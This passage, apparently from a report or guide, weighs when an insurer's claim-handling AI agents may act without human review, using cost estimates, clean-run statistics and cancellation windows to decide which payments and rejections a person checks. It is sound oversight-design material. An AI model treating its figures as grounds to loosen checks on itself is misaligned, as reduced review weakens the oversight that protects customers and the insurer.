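The triage agent can work alone once software checks its dates. The assessment agent can approve food claims alone, but a person should read its rejections. The coordinator rarely needs attention from day to day, but an hour spent reviewing a change to its rules is very worthwhile because the change affects every claim. Sixty one-minute reviews of food payments would take the same hour and avert about $6.50 in losses.

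The $400 loss from a wrong rejection includes the customer's loss. If the insurer counted only its own money, wrongly rejecting a $180 claim would count as saving $180, and it would never pay for the check. The claims director therefore has to decide whose losses count before anyone uses the rule. Some harms should not go into the table. A customer whose insulin has spoiled may be in danger, so software should send any claim that mentions medicine straight to a person.

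People who favour fixed limits would choose the same setting for food payments, but for different reasons. They would cap each payment and each day's total, so they would not need to estimate how often the agent errs, which is an advantage when the estimate is a guess. They would not let the agent make the $20,000 flood payment, however well it performed.

Having a person approve every irreversible payment, as Singapore's ministry advised, is hard to justify for food payments. Checking 10,000 of them a year would cost $10,000 and avert losses of about $1,080. The case for human approval is much stronger for rejections.

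Anyone who wants to extend autonomy as a track record builds up can use the rule to decide when to stop checking. The $1 check on a $180 payment costs more than it saves once the failure rate is below about 1 in 108. By the calculation for clean runs, about 320 payments without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low. If reviewers notice only 60 per cent of failures, it would take about 540 payments with no failure noticed, which is less than three weeks' work at 40 claims a day. For the flood payment, the break-even rate is about 1 in 2,400, and the insurer would need at least 7,200 clean runs. It may never have that many, so a person should continue to approve these payments.

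Shared roles and rules mostly change how much is lost when an agent makes a mistake. If an agent orders a $3,000 freezer repair by mistake and the marketplace allows a day to cancel, the insurer may lose only a $50 fee. The insurer could then let the agent accept quotes without approval. If orders couldn't be cancelled, it would want a person to approve each one.

After a storm, reviewers run out of time, and $1 a minute no longer reflects the value of their time. The insurer should then compare how much harm each type of check prevents per minute of review. Checking rejections prevents $3 of harm a minute, checking large flood payments prevents $2.40, and checking small food payments prevents about $0.11. The reviewers should check the rejections first and leave the food payments to the gateway.
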